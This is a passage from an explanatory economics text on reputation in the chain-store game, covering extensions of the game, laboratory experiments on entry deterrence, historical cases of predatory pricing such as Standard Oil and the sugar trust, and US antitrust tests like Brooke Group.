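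Suppose that 30 percent of incumbents are capable, and that the others start to imitate them once the chance of publication passes 50 percent. Suppose also that rivals' setup costs are evenly spread and that the incumbent's responses in different markets don't draw on the same resources. A later rival that sees a published response then puts the chance that the incumbent is capable at 50 percent divided by the chance of publication. If publication is certain, 43 percent of less capable incumbents respond, so only half of the incumbents that respond are capable. The later rival therefore enters more markets after seeing a response than it would if publication were rarer.

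When setup costs are evenly spread, publication doesn't change the average number of markets that rivals enter, because two effects cancel out. Rivals are more willing to enter after the incumbent responds, but fewer incumbents fail to respond and so reveal that they are less capable. If an audit revealed capability before the incumbent acted, less capable incumbents would have no reason to imitate capable ones.

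The responses in this model are investments that cut the incumbent's own costs, not price wars or other punishments, but the reasoning about beliefs still applies to those. If challengers know that a fight will have a large audience, they have more reason to suspect that the defender is fighting only to build a reputation.

### Commitments that challengers may misread

The reputation models don't explain where tough defenders come from. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that some may have committed themselves to fight. A defender could do this with a contract that rewards managers for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational defender would choose to commit itself to fight.

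In one model, the defender has a small chance μ, below b, of being able to commit at the start to a complete plan of which entries to fight. Challengers receive a report of the plan that is almost always accurate but could be wrong in any way. A defender who can't commit may announce whatever plan it likes. Under these assumptions, every challenger enters and the defender never fights.

Suppose instead that the committed defender plans some fights, the last of them in town k.

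- Every challenger after town k enters, so a normal defender has nothing to gain by fighting in town k and accommodates.
- Challenger k must stay out. Otherwise the committed defender would do better to leave this costly fight out of its plan.
- In the earlier towns, a normal defender copies the plan exactly in order to keep challenger k away. Challengers therefore learn nothing about its type, and its reputation is still μ when they reach town k.
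- Since μ is below b and a normal defender would accommodate, challenger k enters. This contradicts the second step, so the plan can't contain any fights.

The chance of error in the report matters because challengers already know which plan a committed defender would choose in equilibrium. If the report shows a different plan, they assume the report is wrong. It therefore can't change what they expect, so the defender gains nothing by committing to fight.

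Adolph and Wolfstetter excluded commitments to a random plan. They acknowledged that allowing such commitments might restore an equilibrium in which commitment is useful, as happens in a similar game where types are known. Their result also doesn't apply to defenders who fight out of temperament or habit, since these defenders never chose a plan. A reputation is therefore more secure when challengers are unsure of the defender's character than when they might misread a commitment it chose strategically.

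### Challengers with reputations of their own

When everyone knows the challengers' payoffs, it makes no difference whether the defender meets 20 challengers once each or one rival 20 times. But if the defender isn't sure it can deter the rival, the difference is large, because an ordinary rival, who would lose by being fought, may keep entering in the hope of seeming undeterrable.

Kreps and Wilson solved this game for a single rival when the encounters are so short and frequent that time is effectively continuous. Let s be the rival's reputation, the probability the defender assigns to the rival being undeterrable, and let p be the defender's reputation. A side that gives in reveals its type. After giving in, an ordinary rival stays out for nearly all of the remaining time, and a normal defender accommodates until the end.

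With time t left, a normal defender who fights for a short time h loses h and gains at if the rival gives in. These balance if the rival gives in at a rate of 1/(at). An ordinary rival loses (1 − b)h by continuing and gains bt if the defender gives in, so the defender must give in at a rate of (1 − b)/(bt). As long as neither does, both reputations grow at these same proportional rates. They must reach 1 at the same moment, because neither side would keep fighting an opponent that it knew would never give in. While the fight lasts, the two reputations must therefore satisfy

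p = s^(a(1 − b)/b).

If a is 2 and b is 1/2, this becomes p = s², so a defender's reputation of 10 percent matches a rival's reputation of about 32 percent. When the reputations don't match at the start, the side whose reputation is too low may give in immediately. If it doesn't, its reputation jumps to the matching level.

Suppose the defender's reputation is 10 percent. If the rival's is also 10 percent, there is a 68 percent chance that the rival gives in immediately, and a normal defender expects 68 percent of what it would get from complete deterrence. If the rival's reputation is 50 percent, the rival enters for certain. A normal defender then expects to gain nothing, whether it concedes immediately or fights for a while, because the losses from fighting cancel the gains on average.

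This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side takes losses for as long as it fights and hopes the other will quit first. In the example where both reputations start at 10 percent, a rival who doesn't give in immediately may face a fight lasting up to 90 percent of the series.

One-time challengers don't pretend to be undeterrable, because they have no later encounters in which to use the reputation. Kreps and Wilson considered a series of such challengers who are either all ordinary or all undeterrable, and the defender doesn't know which. If they are ordinary, the first one nearly always stays out, because it would take all the losses from pretending and only later challengers would benefit. A normal defender may still fight the first few entries, so that ordinary challengers aren't tempted to pretend.

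*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* finds that facing several long-lived opponents can severely restrict the reputation that a very patient defender could have built against just one.

### Opponents met at the same time

A fight can deter only challengers who haven't yet decided whether to enter. If 20 challengers all make a single, final decision at the same moment, fighting one of them can't influence the others. A reputation can matter if the contests instead continue for some time and each opponent can watch the rest.

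Fudenberg and Kreps (1987), in *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, studied an incumbent facing several opponents at once. They found that adding opponents strengthens its reputation under some conditions, much as it does when opponents arrive in turn, but has a very different effect under others. They also found that the incumbent may prefer that its opponents not see one another's contests.

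Suppose that nine of ten opponents would eventually give in and the tenth never will. If all ten can watch every contest, conceding to the tenth reveals that the defender is normal, so it has to keep fighting all ten to hold off the nine. If each sees only its own contest, the defender can concede to the tenth and go on bluffing the others. The drawback of separate contests is that a successful fight impresses only the opponent who was in it.

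| What the reputation needs | What breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A patient defender | δ is no higher than x/(x + v) | A normal defender accommodates the first entry, and only a reputation already above b deters |
| Little outside news | Signals expose a bluff before it has repaid the cost of a fight | Above a finite fighting cost, full deterrence fails however patient the defender is |
| A clear view of its conduct | Challengers see only noisy signals of what it did | Small lapses eventually expose a normal defender, though it may gain a lot first |
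| A long enough record | Challengers see only recent encounters | Old fights and old accommodations both stop counting, but in some games a short record is enough |
| Fights that normal defenders rarely copy | Wide publicity encourages imitation | Each published fight is weaker evidence |
| Toughness that isn't a strategic choice | The defender chooses its commitment, and challengers may misread it | Every challenger enters and the defender never fights |
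| Challengers with no reputation to protect | One rival returns repeatedly and may be undeterrable | A war of attrition, in which a normal defender may expect to gain nothing |
| Challengers who arrive in turn | The defender faces all its opponents at once | Reputation may work much as before or very differently, and the defender may prefer separate contests |

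## Laboratory tests of the chain-store game

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs, the length of the series, what each challenger sees and the share of tough defenders, none of which anyone controls in a market. This lets them test four predictions of the Kreps and Wilson solution. Normal defenders should fight early entries. They should give up as the end approaches, as Selten also expected. Early challengers should be more likely to enter in a short series than in a long one. In the last few encounters, both sides should randomize with exact probabilities determined by the payoffs. In experiments, defenders do fight early and give up near the end, though not exactly when the theory predicts. The number of challengers matters less than the theory implies, and the prediction of exact probabilities is the least accurate of the four.

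### Early fighting

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested early fighting, late collapse and the exact probabilities together, using a lending game with much the same logic as the chain-store game. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend, and after a loan the borrower repays or defaults. Repaying corresponds to fighting, because a normal borrower loses by it now but may get more loans later. An honest borrower, who prefers to repay even in a single encounter, corresponds to the tough defender.

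Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, re-analysed the data and reported the payoffs for the sessions in which one borrower in three was honest. A lender got 40 for a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and got 10 for refusing. It should therefore lend if the chance of repayment is above 110/140, or about 0.79, which corresponds to b in the chain-store game. A normal borrower got 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 without a loan. The chain-store formulas imply that a normal borrower should always repay the first three loans and sometimes default from the fourth onwards.

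Subjects played the whole series roughly 70 to 100 times per session. As the theory predicts, normal borrowers repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end, but they repaid more often, and kept repaying for longer, than predicted. Lenders occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted, which the theory rules out.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a "homemade prior", a belief lenders may arrive with that some borrowers with normal payoffs will behave honestly anyway. A homemade prior of 17 percent fitted the data best. In the sessions with one honest borrower in three, it raises the starting reputation from 0.33 to about 0.45, which postpones the first default from the fourth loan to the fifth. They estimated nearly the same homemade prior when 10 percent of borrowers were honest and when none were.

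Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, studied the chain-store game with a defender facing eight different challengers. They tested whether defenders fight early and stop near the end, along with other details of the Kreps and Wilson solution. Normal defenders often fought every early entry, whether or not the experimenters had included any tough defenders. Without tough defenders, Selten's induction should apply if the challengers trust their information about the payoffs, but Schmidt reports that the data did not support it. Real people seem to have enough doubts of their own to make fighting worthwhile. However, Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions.

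Sundali's dissertation, *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, reports three chain-store experiments that tested whether defenders could deter entry. Challengers entered in 459 of 550 trials, or 83 percent. Some defenders tried to deter them, mostly without success. The overall rate is a harsh measure of deterrence because it includes last encounters and entries against defenders who had already accommodated, where even the reputation models predict entry. Still, the result is closer to the prediction of Selten's induction argument than anything Jung and colleagues found. The dissertation suggests that more challengers or larger payoffs might make deterrence work, but its experiments don't establish how many challengers it would take.

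### Exact probabilities

In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Neral and Ochs (1992) tested whether behaviour changes with payoffs as the theory predicts, and their work cast doubt on the homemade prior as a simple repair. They first used Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs in a series of six encounters and got similar results. They then reduced what a normal borrower gained by defaulting.

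The prediction for this change is odd. When both sides randomize, each side's probabilities must make the *other* side indifferent. A borrower's chance of repaying therefore depends on the lenders' payoffs, which hadn't changed, so borrowers should have behaved as before. The lenders' behaviour should have changed. If R is the payoff from defaulting, a borrower gives up R − 60 by repaying, and another loan is worth R − 10 to it. The chance of getting that loan must therefore be

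(R − 60)/(R − 10).

With R at 150, this is 64 percent, but if R fell to 100, it would be 44 percent. So lenders should lend less when borrowers have less to gain from cheating. By the same logic, reducing the defender's losses from fighting in the chain-store game brings in more challengers near the end.

Subjects' behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction. Neral and Ochs also concluded that a homemade prior like Camerer and Weigelt's could not explain this change.

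This failure counts more against the Kreps and Wilson version than against reputation models in general. In the Milgrom and Roberts model, defenders differ privately in what a fight costs them, and lower costs lead to more fighting and less entry. If borrowers similarly differ in how much they dislike cheating, a smaller reward for default should lead rational players to repay and lend more, as common sense suggests.

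Schmidt's re-analysis found a further problem. Camerer and Weigelt had calculated the homemade prior from the first encounter in which many borrowers defaulted. Schmidt estimated it from all encounters except those in the first third of each session, when subjects were still learning.

| Sessions | Estimated homemade prior |
|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 20% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest | 19% |
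| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest | 7% |
| Neral and Ochs, original payoffs | 6% |
| Neral and Ochs, smaller gain from default | 30% |

Allowing for some extra doubt clearly helps the theory fit the data. Schmidt rejected the standard theory in 14 of 15 sessions, but rejected the version with a homemade prior in only 4. The standard theory described behaviour no better than a coin toss in the sessions with no honest borrowers. But the size of the prior isn't stable. It may be reasonable to expect more honesty when dishonesty pays less, but researchers then have to estimate the prior again for each set of payoffs, so they can't use it to predict much in advance.

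### Four challengers or eight

Tingley and Walter (2011) varied the number of challengers in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*. Some Princeton students played a series with four challengers and others a series with eight, each repeated four times. One defender in three was tough. The payoffs came from Jung and colleagues. A normal defender got 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for accommodating and 70 for fighting, so v is 140, x is 90 and a is about 1.56.

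Defenders chose their reply before learning whether the challenger had entered, as in Trockel's version of the game. In a follow-up with a single encounter, this order of moves made almost no difference. Normal defenders in the follow-up chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, so the much higher rates in the repeated game can't come mainly from a preference for fighting.

Under the theory, a normal defender facing eight challengers should fight the first three for certain, and those three should stay out. With only four challengers, the defender should randomize from the start. Tingley and Walter found little difference between the two games.

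| Choice in the first encounter | Kreps and Wilson's solution | What subjects did |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger enters, series of eight | Never | The vast majority entered |
| Normal defender fights, series of eight | Always | Less than half fought |
| Challenger enters, series of four | Always | More than 80% entered |
| Normal defender fights, series of four | About half to two thirds of the time | Less than half fought |

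Kreps and Wilson's solution gives different predictions for the series of four from those in Tingley and Walter's article. Tingley and Walter expected about 36 percent of challengers to enter in each encounter as long as the defender had never accommodated. That is correct after a fight has raised the defender's reputation exactly to the threshold, since challengers should then stay out with probability 1/a, or 64 percent. But when the first of four challengers arrives, nobody has tested the defender, and its reputation is still 1/3. Tingley and Walter say that a normal defender in the longer series should start randomizing with five encounters left, which requires 1/3 to be below b⁴. Under the same condition, a challenger should enter with four encounters left. So the first challengers in the short series behaved much as the solution requires, and its predictions fail mainly in the long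 series.

That failure began with the defenders, who fought the first of eight challengers 24 percentage points less often than the first of four, when they should have fought more often. They improved with practice, but even in the last repetition about half of normal defenders accommodated the first of eight. The first challenger's chance of meeting a fight was then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 67 percent. With these payoffs, deterring entry required a chance of at least 76 percent, so entering was still the challenger's best choice.

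Some challengers may simply have resented a game that gave them 95 points for staying out and the defender 300. But they may also have known what to expect, because people seem to be good at predicting one another in these games. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002), which drew on 25,000 observations, found that subjects' reported beliefs were extremely accurate.

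From the third encounter onwards, defenders who had never accommodated deterred challengers in both the short and long series. Defenders who fought the first entry earned less in that encounter but more in later ones. Tingley and Walter found that many normal defenders either nearly always fought or nearly always accommodated, and almost half never tried to build a reputation. This helps explain why deterrence worked, but only after the first encounters. If half of normal defenders accommodate the first entry, fighting it raises a defender's reputation from 1/3 to 1/2, and a normal defender who fights it is probably one of the persistent fighters.

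### Late collapse and returning challengers

Most normal defenders accommodated the last challenger, as every version of the theory predicts, but fighting dropped off more suddenly than predicted. With two encounters left, at most about 44 percent of normal defenders with a clean record should in theory fight. Tingley and Walter report that 50 percent of the inexperienced ones fought in the experiment by Jung and colleagues, only slightly more than predicted, and that the rate in their own experiment was higher still.

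Practice barely changed this excessive fighting, probably because it hardly reduced defenders' earnings. Once challengers enter at the predicted rate of 36 percent, fighting and accommodating are equally good for a normal defender until the last encounter, so a defender who fights too often has no losses to learn from. Accommodating too early reduces earnings much more, and defenders did learn to do it less.

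The persistence of individual defenders also undermines Kreps and Wilson's result that one returning rival with known payoffs is no different from a series of one-time challengers. In *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011) found that a single returning challenger entered significantly more often than one-time challengers. Defenders were more predictable than the theory's randomizing allows, so learning how one of them behaved was worth more than the theory predicts. A returning challenger can use that information itself, while a one-time challenger takes the risk of entering to learn something only others can use.

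In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005) offer a different account of how reputations form. Their challengers learn from experience instead of solving the game, and far-sighted defenders fight to influence what they learn. Across 28 sessions of trust and entry games, their model fitted the data much better than standard equilibrium models. They estimated that most of the long-lived players were far-sighted, so defenders seem able to fight for the sake of later encounters without anyone working out the equilibrium.

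### Students, small sums and real defenders

We may learn little about firms or states from students playing for small sums. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, a fight cost the defender 4.5 cents and a challenger who stayed out was worth 7 cents. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object more to the game than to the use of students. They think Jung and colleagues simplified the available choices so much that the results carry over poorly to real markets, and that no experimental design yet reliably produces predatory pricing. *Hunting Unicorns?* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019) reports a market experiment with an incumbent and one potential entrant, in which the threat of price cuts after entry did discourage entry. But those prices stayed above cost, so the incumbent may have sacrificed much less than a defender does in the chain-store game.

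The usual reply is that the theory is meant to hold for any rational player. Multiplying every payoff by a billion leaves a and b unchanged, so the predictions are the same for cents and for billions of dollars. This is a good reason to count the failures against the theory, but a poor one to count the successes as evidence about governments, because students might build reputations for reasons that don't apply to a cabinet or a board of directors. Tingley and Walter don't claim that the successes are such evidence, though they point out that Princeton students, like leaders, have come through a demanding selection and that leaders also differ in ability and temperament.

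Larger stakes would probably reduce careless mistakes, but experience may matter more. Camerer and Weigelt's subjects played the same series dozens of times, whereas a firm or a state may face only one series of challengers. The closest laboratory match is a subject's first series, which is when normal defenders in Tingley and Walter's experiment were most likely to accommodate the first challenger. On this evidence, an inexperienced defender is more likely to fight too little at the start than too much. Defenders who did fight had an advantage that few real defenders share, because every later challenger saw an accurate record of what they had done.

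## Evidence from predatory pricing: what firms did and how courts judged it

Real price wars are much less well documented than laboratory experiments, and researchers must first establish whether a fight took place. Predatory pricing means pricing at a loss to drive out, discipline or deter rivals. A low price doesn't prove it, because prices also fall when competition is healthy. Showing that a firm fought for its reputation is even harder, because it requires evidence that the fight changed other rivals' expectations and that the firm gained from this.

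### Standard Oil and the case for buying rivals

Standard Oil refined most of America's oil in the late nineteenth century. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the company broken up, partly because it had cut prices in local markets to suppress competition. The case was the standard example of successful predation until McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, examined the trial record of more than 13,500 pages. He concluded that Standard had seldom or never cut prices to destroy competitors, and that doing so would have been foolish.

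McGee compared fighting a rival with buying it.

- To force the price down, a large firm has to serve the customers it attracts. With 75 percent of the market, it sells three times as much as all its rivals combined, so at equal costs it also loses about three times as much.
- The rivals can close temporarily, leave the large firm to bear the losses, and reopen when it raises its price.
- Even if the rivals go bankrupt, their plants still exist, and somebody else can buy and run them.
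- Buying a rival avoids these problems. The large firm can pay more than the rival is worth as a competitor and still gain, because its monopoly profits start immediately.

McGee was right that x, the loss from one fight, is usually large for a dominant firm. But he considered one market at a time and left out the effect on challengers elsewhere. If they are watching, a generous buyout may encourage them to set up a business in order to sell it. In an example from McGee's own evidence, Standard bought out an oil dealer named Joseph for what a witness called "a darned sight more than the old trap was worth". Joseph had agreed to leave the oil business, but he soon came back, built another plant, started cutting prices and sold out to Standard again.

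In the trial record, McGee found few claims that Standard had used price cuts against other refiners, although it had bought 123 refineries. Among the firms that sold oil to shops and households, he counted fewer than ten small dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed related to local price cuts.

Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, found considerable evidence of predatory pricing in the same record. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, reviews their findings. In the South, Standard priced below its variable costs, the costs that rise with output, to eliminate a competitor, Red C. The manager who set its prices in Minnesota acknowledged selling oil there at a loss for most of 1903 and 1904. In the Boston area, Standard cut prices until another refiner, Cornplanter, agreed to give up its freedom to set prices and 80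 percent of its sales. Within a few days, the price of oil rose from 6.5 to 10 cents.

Leslie criticises Dalton and Esposito for defining predation too broadly. Their definition would cover an efficient firm that undercut a rival without selling at a loss. But the examples of pricing below cost don't depend on the definition, and some evidence comes from outside the trial. A federal report of 1907 found that Standard's company in St. Louis had turned a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon into a loss of 1.3 cents to attack new competitors. McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, and he often treated disputed testimony as disproved.

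Standard therefore probably priced at a loss in some places, but there is much less evidence that this frightened anyone else. McGee noticed that most of the former employees who testified about Standard's ruthless tactics had gone into the oil business and prospered. Standard fired one of them, H. C. Boardman, who then opened a business in Augusta in 1904 and quickly captured a third of the trade. Leslie suggests that another, C. J. Castle, may have had reason to know that Standard wouldn't fight in the market he was entering, since it often tolerated small competitors. If so, a reputation could still have deterred outsiders who knew Standard less well.

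### What rivals sold out for: tobacco and sugar

McGee wrote that predation could be profitable if it saved a firm more on buying its rivals than the firm lost in the price war. He suggested that researchers could therefore test his argument by looking at what dominant firms paid for their rivals.

Burns (1986) studied American Tobacco, which bought many of its competitors around the turn of the twentieth century. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) reports his finding that predation lowered the price the company paid for the firms it attacked and also for other competitors. A firm under attack may sell for less just because the price war has used up its cash, but a lower price for a firm that was not attacked suggests that it expected to be next.

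American Tobacco's methods make this evidence harder to interpret. It made many of its price cuts through "bogus independents", companies it secretly controlled, so that rivals would think the market had become fiercely competitive. A rival who believed this might sell its business cheaply without thinking that American Tobacco itself was tough, because hidden price cuts can change what rivals expect but can't give the company behind them a reputation for fighting.

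Genesove and Mullin studied the gains and losses from predation in the American sugar industry between 1887 and 1914. The Sugar Trust began as a merger of 18 refiners with 80 percent of the industry's capacity. Refined sugar prices rose by 16 percent, and new refiners soon entered. The trust, which later became the American Sugar Refining Company, fought two long price wars.

The first price war began when Claus Spreckels, a Californian refiner, opened a large plant in Philadelphia in December 1889. It ended in 1892, when the trust bought his plant and those of three other refiners in the city. The second came after a new refinery, Doscher, and the country's biggest coffee roaster, Arbuckle Brothers, entered in 1898. It ended in 1900, when Doscher merged with two other refiners to form the National, a company controlled by the trust's president, Henry Havemeyer. Arbuckle Brothers stayed in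 the industry.

Sugar refining was simple enough for Genesove and Mullin to estimate its costs quite precisely. A refiner spent about 26 cents per 100 pounds, not counting the raw sugar. In both wars, the margin between refined and raw sugar prices fell below this level for weeks at a time. Because others might dispute the cost estimate, Genesove and Mullin also calculated the lowest prices that ordinary competition would have produced. Prices in the second war were well below these, even assuming that refining cost nothing apart from the raw sugar.

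The trust paused its price wars in the summer, when fruit canning raised the demand for sugar. Its rivals were producing as much as they could, so the trust would have made most of the extra sales and borne most of the losses from low prices. In the second war, it fought as long as it lost no more than about $4 for every $1 of profit it took from the entrants. McGee was therefore right that a dominant firm loses more than its rivals, but the trust still found predation worthwhile.

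Genesove and Mullin estimate that the second war cost the trust $21.13 million. The table gives the yearly gain from each possible benefit as a percentage of this loss.

| Possible benefit | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Cheaper purchase of three refiners, if they would otherwise have expected the profits of the mid-1890s | 19.3% |
| Cheaper purchase of the same refiners, if they would otherwise have expected strong competition | 4.4% |
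| Less new entry, if the trust controlled the National | About 10% |
| Less new entry, if the National was independent | 3.2% at most |
| A larger share of sales in a later cartel | 3.7% at most |
| Convincing the three refiners that the trust had low costs | 2.3% |

The largest return came from buying rivals cheaply. The trust guaranteed the owners of the three refineries a total of about $424,000 a year, although those refineries would have earned $1.36 million a year even in a strongly competitive market. The owners probably sold for so little because they expected the trust to keep fighting, as it had in 18 of the previous 22 months.

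The firms might instead have run out of money, but Genesove and Mullin found no sign of unpaid bills, pressure from creditors or other financial trouble. They also admit a circularity in their argument. A reputation for predation can form only if rivals think a firm might prey on them for some other reason, and none of the other reasons they examined could clearly justify the price war alone. They argue that the returns from these other motives were too low to explain the war but high enough for a rival to take seriously.

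The end of the first war gives clearer evidence that the trust was managing its rivals' beliefs. By mid-1891, Havemeyer had secretly bought 45 percent of Spreckels's Philadelphia plant, so he had little reason to keep fighting him. Yet prices fell again that October. The three other Philadelphia refiners thought the war was continuing and sold out for stock worth $10.81 million. If they had known about the deal, they could have expected profits of about $4.45 million a year, so the sale price was less than two and a half years of those profits. Many of the sellers learned of the secret purchase only from testimony in 1912.

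The trust's price wars may also have deterred new entrants. Independent refiners added 613,000 pounds of daily capacity a year before the second war and 347,000 a year after it. Genesove and Mullin note that the gaps between major challenges also grew longer, as they would if the trust's reputation were growing. But two wars are not much evidence for a trend, and entry may also have slowed because few people knew how to run a sugar refinery and some of them had just sold out to the trust.

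The trust's behaviour doesn't fit the simplest reputation models well. Five small refiners entered in the years after the first price war, and the trust tolerated them for some time. Havemeyer said of a refiner he had left alone that "we could make our dividend without fighting him". In the Kreps and Wilson model, this tolerance would have destroyed the trust's reputation for fighting. Its rivals may have thought that it would fight only large entrants, so they could infer little about how it would treat a large entrant from its tolerance of a small one.

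The wars also did not make entry a bad investment. Spreckels earned 18.4 percent a year on his Philadelphia plant, and one small refiner that the trust fought only after five profitable years earned over 28 percent. Doscher was the only entrant to lose money. His plant had cost $4 million, and he sold it for $2.24 million. Arbuckle Brothers refused to sell. It had its own reasons for refining sugar because it owned a patented packaging machine, and it resembled the challengers in the Milgrom and Roberts model that cannot be deterred.

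### Rivals who run out of money

A price war can also drive out a rival by cutting off its funding, even if nobody else is watching. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan explain in *Predatory Pricing* that lenders guard against bad management by threatening to withdraw their money if profits are low. When a price war reduces a firm's profits, its bank can't easily tell whether the war or the management is responsible, so it may stop lending even to a sound business. Economists call this the long purse theory because the firm with more money wins.

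The theory applies only if the rival depends on outside money and its lenders base their decisions on its early results. The price war must hurt those results enough to put the funding at risk. The incumbent must know about this weakness and have better access to money than the rival does.

Bolton and colleagues illustrate the theory with a cable television monopoly in Sacramento, California. A new company raised $6 million and wired an area of 5,000 homes, as a first step into a market of 400,000. The incumbent cut its monthly price there to as little as $1 and gave free televisions to people who had already signed up with the entrant. The entrant needed 25 to 30 percent of the homes to break even, but it connected only 170 and soon stopped expanding.

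The incumbent spent about $1 million on this campaign and estimated that it avoided losing $16.5 million a year to competition. One year of those savings would have covered both the campaign and the $12 million it later paid to settle a lawsuit. The incumbent wrote in an internal memo about sending a message to the entrant's bankers, which suggests that it was trying to cut off the entrant's funding. Nobody else entered after this attempt and an earlier one had failed, so the campaign may also have given the incumbent a reputation for fighting. One way to separate the two explanations would be to study entrants that didn't need bank loans, since only a reputation could deter them.

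*Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) makes this kind of comparison for British shipping between 1879 and 1929. Cartels, groups of shipping lines that had agreed not to compete, dominated the main routes. When a new line entered, the cartel either started a price war or admitted it without a fight. Scott Morton found that cartels tended to fight the weaker entrants, meaning those that were smaller, had less money or experience, or entered when trade was poor. She took this as support for the long purse theory.

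This pattern suggests that the cartels weren't trying to convince everyone they would fight every entrant, since they openly accommodated strong ones. They could still have wanted a reputation for fighting weak entrants, but the results don't require that explanation. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999) found that the cartels were also 40 percent less likely to prey on entrants whose owners had high social status, perhaps because the cartels expected such owners to be reliable partners.

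Predation can also fail because the attack doesn't hurt the entrant enough. Troesken's *Exclusive Dealing and the Whiskey Trust, 1890-1895* describes a dominant distiller that bribed distributors not to carry competing brands. New firms kept entering, partly because they could set up their own distribution cheaply. A record of such attacks would not deter challengers, even if they were certain they would be attacked too.

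### Whether managers have reason to fight

In most reputation models, a firm is a single decision-maker, but in practice managers start price wars and shareholders bear most of the losses. In 1999 John Lott argued that managers had little reason to start them, because their pay depended on short-run profits. In the chain-store game, such a manager has a low discount factor even if the firm is patient. A firm that wanted a credible reputation would have to reward its managers for fighting or protect their jobs while it lost money. Lott compared firms accused of predation with other firms and found little sign of such arrangements.

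Bolton and colleagues reply that Lott misunderstood how firms pay their managers, and that his statistics don't support his conclusion. Another problem is that many of the accused firms in his comparison may have been innocent. Koller's 1969 survey of 23 court cases found attempted predation in only seven. If accusations are usually wrong, a study of accused firms might easily miss unusual arrangements for managers at the few real predators.

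Havemeyer, who managed the sugar trust, was keener to fight than one of its owners. Genesove and Mullin recount that, during the first price war, a nervous director quietly bought control of the trust and reached a tentative agreement with Spreckels. Havemeyer stopped the deal by threatening to resign and build competing refineries. He admitted years later that the threat was empty because building them would have taken too long.

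### Which findings need a reputation

The table compares reputation with the main alternative explanation for each finding.

| Finding | Is a reputation needed to explain it? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| American Tobacco bought bystanders cheaply | Probably | Rivals expected fierce competition in general, partly because of the bogus independents |
| The sugar trust bought refiners cheaply | Probably | The refiners were short of money, though there is no direct evidence of this |
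| Less new refining capacity after the second sugar war | Not necessarily | Few people could run a refinery, and some had sold out |
| Standard Oil forced Cornplanter into an agreement | No | Standard wanted to discipline one particular rival |
| Shipping cartels fought weak entrants | No | Weak entrants ran out of money sooner |
| The Sacramento cable company drove out an entrant | No | Low early sales cut off the entrant's funding |

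The two findings most favourable to reputation concern the price of buying existing rivals. The evidence that reputation deters new rivals, as in the chain-store game, is weaker. This may be partly because researchers can observe the price of a refinery but not the entry that was deterred. Bolton and colleagues do mention a close match to Selten's story, in which a Canadian supermarket chain built new stores near those of an entrant, apparently to force losses on it. The chain's own stores lost money too.

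### How US courts test for predation

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids firms to monopolize a market, and US courts treat predatory pricing as one way of doing so. From 1936, a separate law against price discrimination made it risky for a large firm to cut prices in one area if this hurt a small local competitor. Plaintiffs won 77 percent of the reported cases in this period, though Bolton and colleagues think some of those plaintiffs should have lost.

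In 1975 the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed a simple rule that a price is predatory only if it is below average variable cost, the variable cost per unit. Over the next seven years, plaintiffs' success rate fell to 8 percent. It recovered to 17 percent in the following decade, as courts also began to consider the firm's intentions and market structure.

The Supreme Court then made such cases much harder to win. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese competitors of a long conspiracy to sell at a loss. The Court found the alleged conspiracy implausible and required stronger evidence than usual before such a claim could go to trial. Relying partly on McGee and Koller, it cited a consensus that predatory pricing was "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

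This was weak support for so strong a statement, because Koller had found successful predation in 4 of his 23 cases, which is not especially rare. Zerbe and Cooper later examined 40 cases up to 1982 and found predatory pricing in 27. Both studies covered only cases that reached the courts and had informative trial records, so they left out rivals who settled, sold out or did as the predator wanted.

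*Brooke Group* (1993) established the test that US federal courts still use. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its own costs and had a dangerous probability of recoupment, meaning that it was likely to earn back its losses through higher profits later. The Supreme Court reasoned that without recoupment, consumers simply enjoy low prices at the defendant's expense.

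Reputation can change the result of the recoupment test. Suppose a price war costs a chain $6 million in one town and later raises its profits there by only $1 million. The chain hasn't recouped its losses in that town. But if the war also keeps rivals out of 20 other towns, and keeping them out is worth $500,000 per town, the chain gains another $10 million. A court that looked only at the first town would wrongly conclude that predation was unprofitable.

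The facts of *Brooke Group* show how much evidence a plaintiff needs. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, introduced cheap unbranded cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson responded with its own. According to Bolton and colleagues, Brown & Williamson sold its unbranded cigarettes below average variable cost for 18 months and lost millions of dollars. Liggett then gave in and raised its price. List prices rose by 71 percent for unbranded cigarettes and 39 percent for branded ones.

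Liggett still lost because the Court thought Brown & Williamson was unlikely to recoup its losses. With only 12 percent of the cigarette market, Brown & Williamson could do so only if the other large makers also kept their prices high without an explicit agreement. Bolton and colleagues object that the Court ignored what Brown & Williamson might gain by deterring later price cuts, including cuts to branded cigarettes.

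Over the next six years, defendants won 34 of 37 reported predatory pricing cases and settled the other three. Many of the claims were weak, and in 12 cases the defendant had too small a market share or the market was otherwise unsuitable for predation. But defendants won 33 of those 34 cases through summary procedures, which include rulings before trial and decisions to set aside a jury's verdict.

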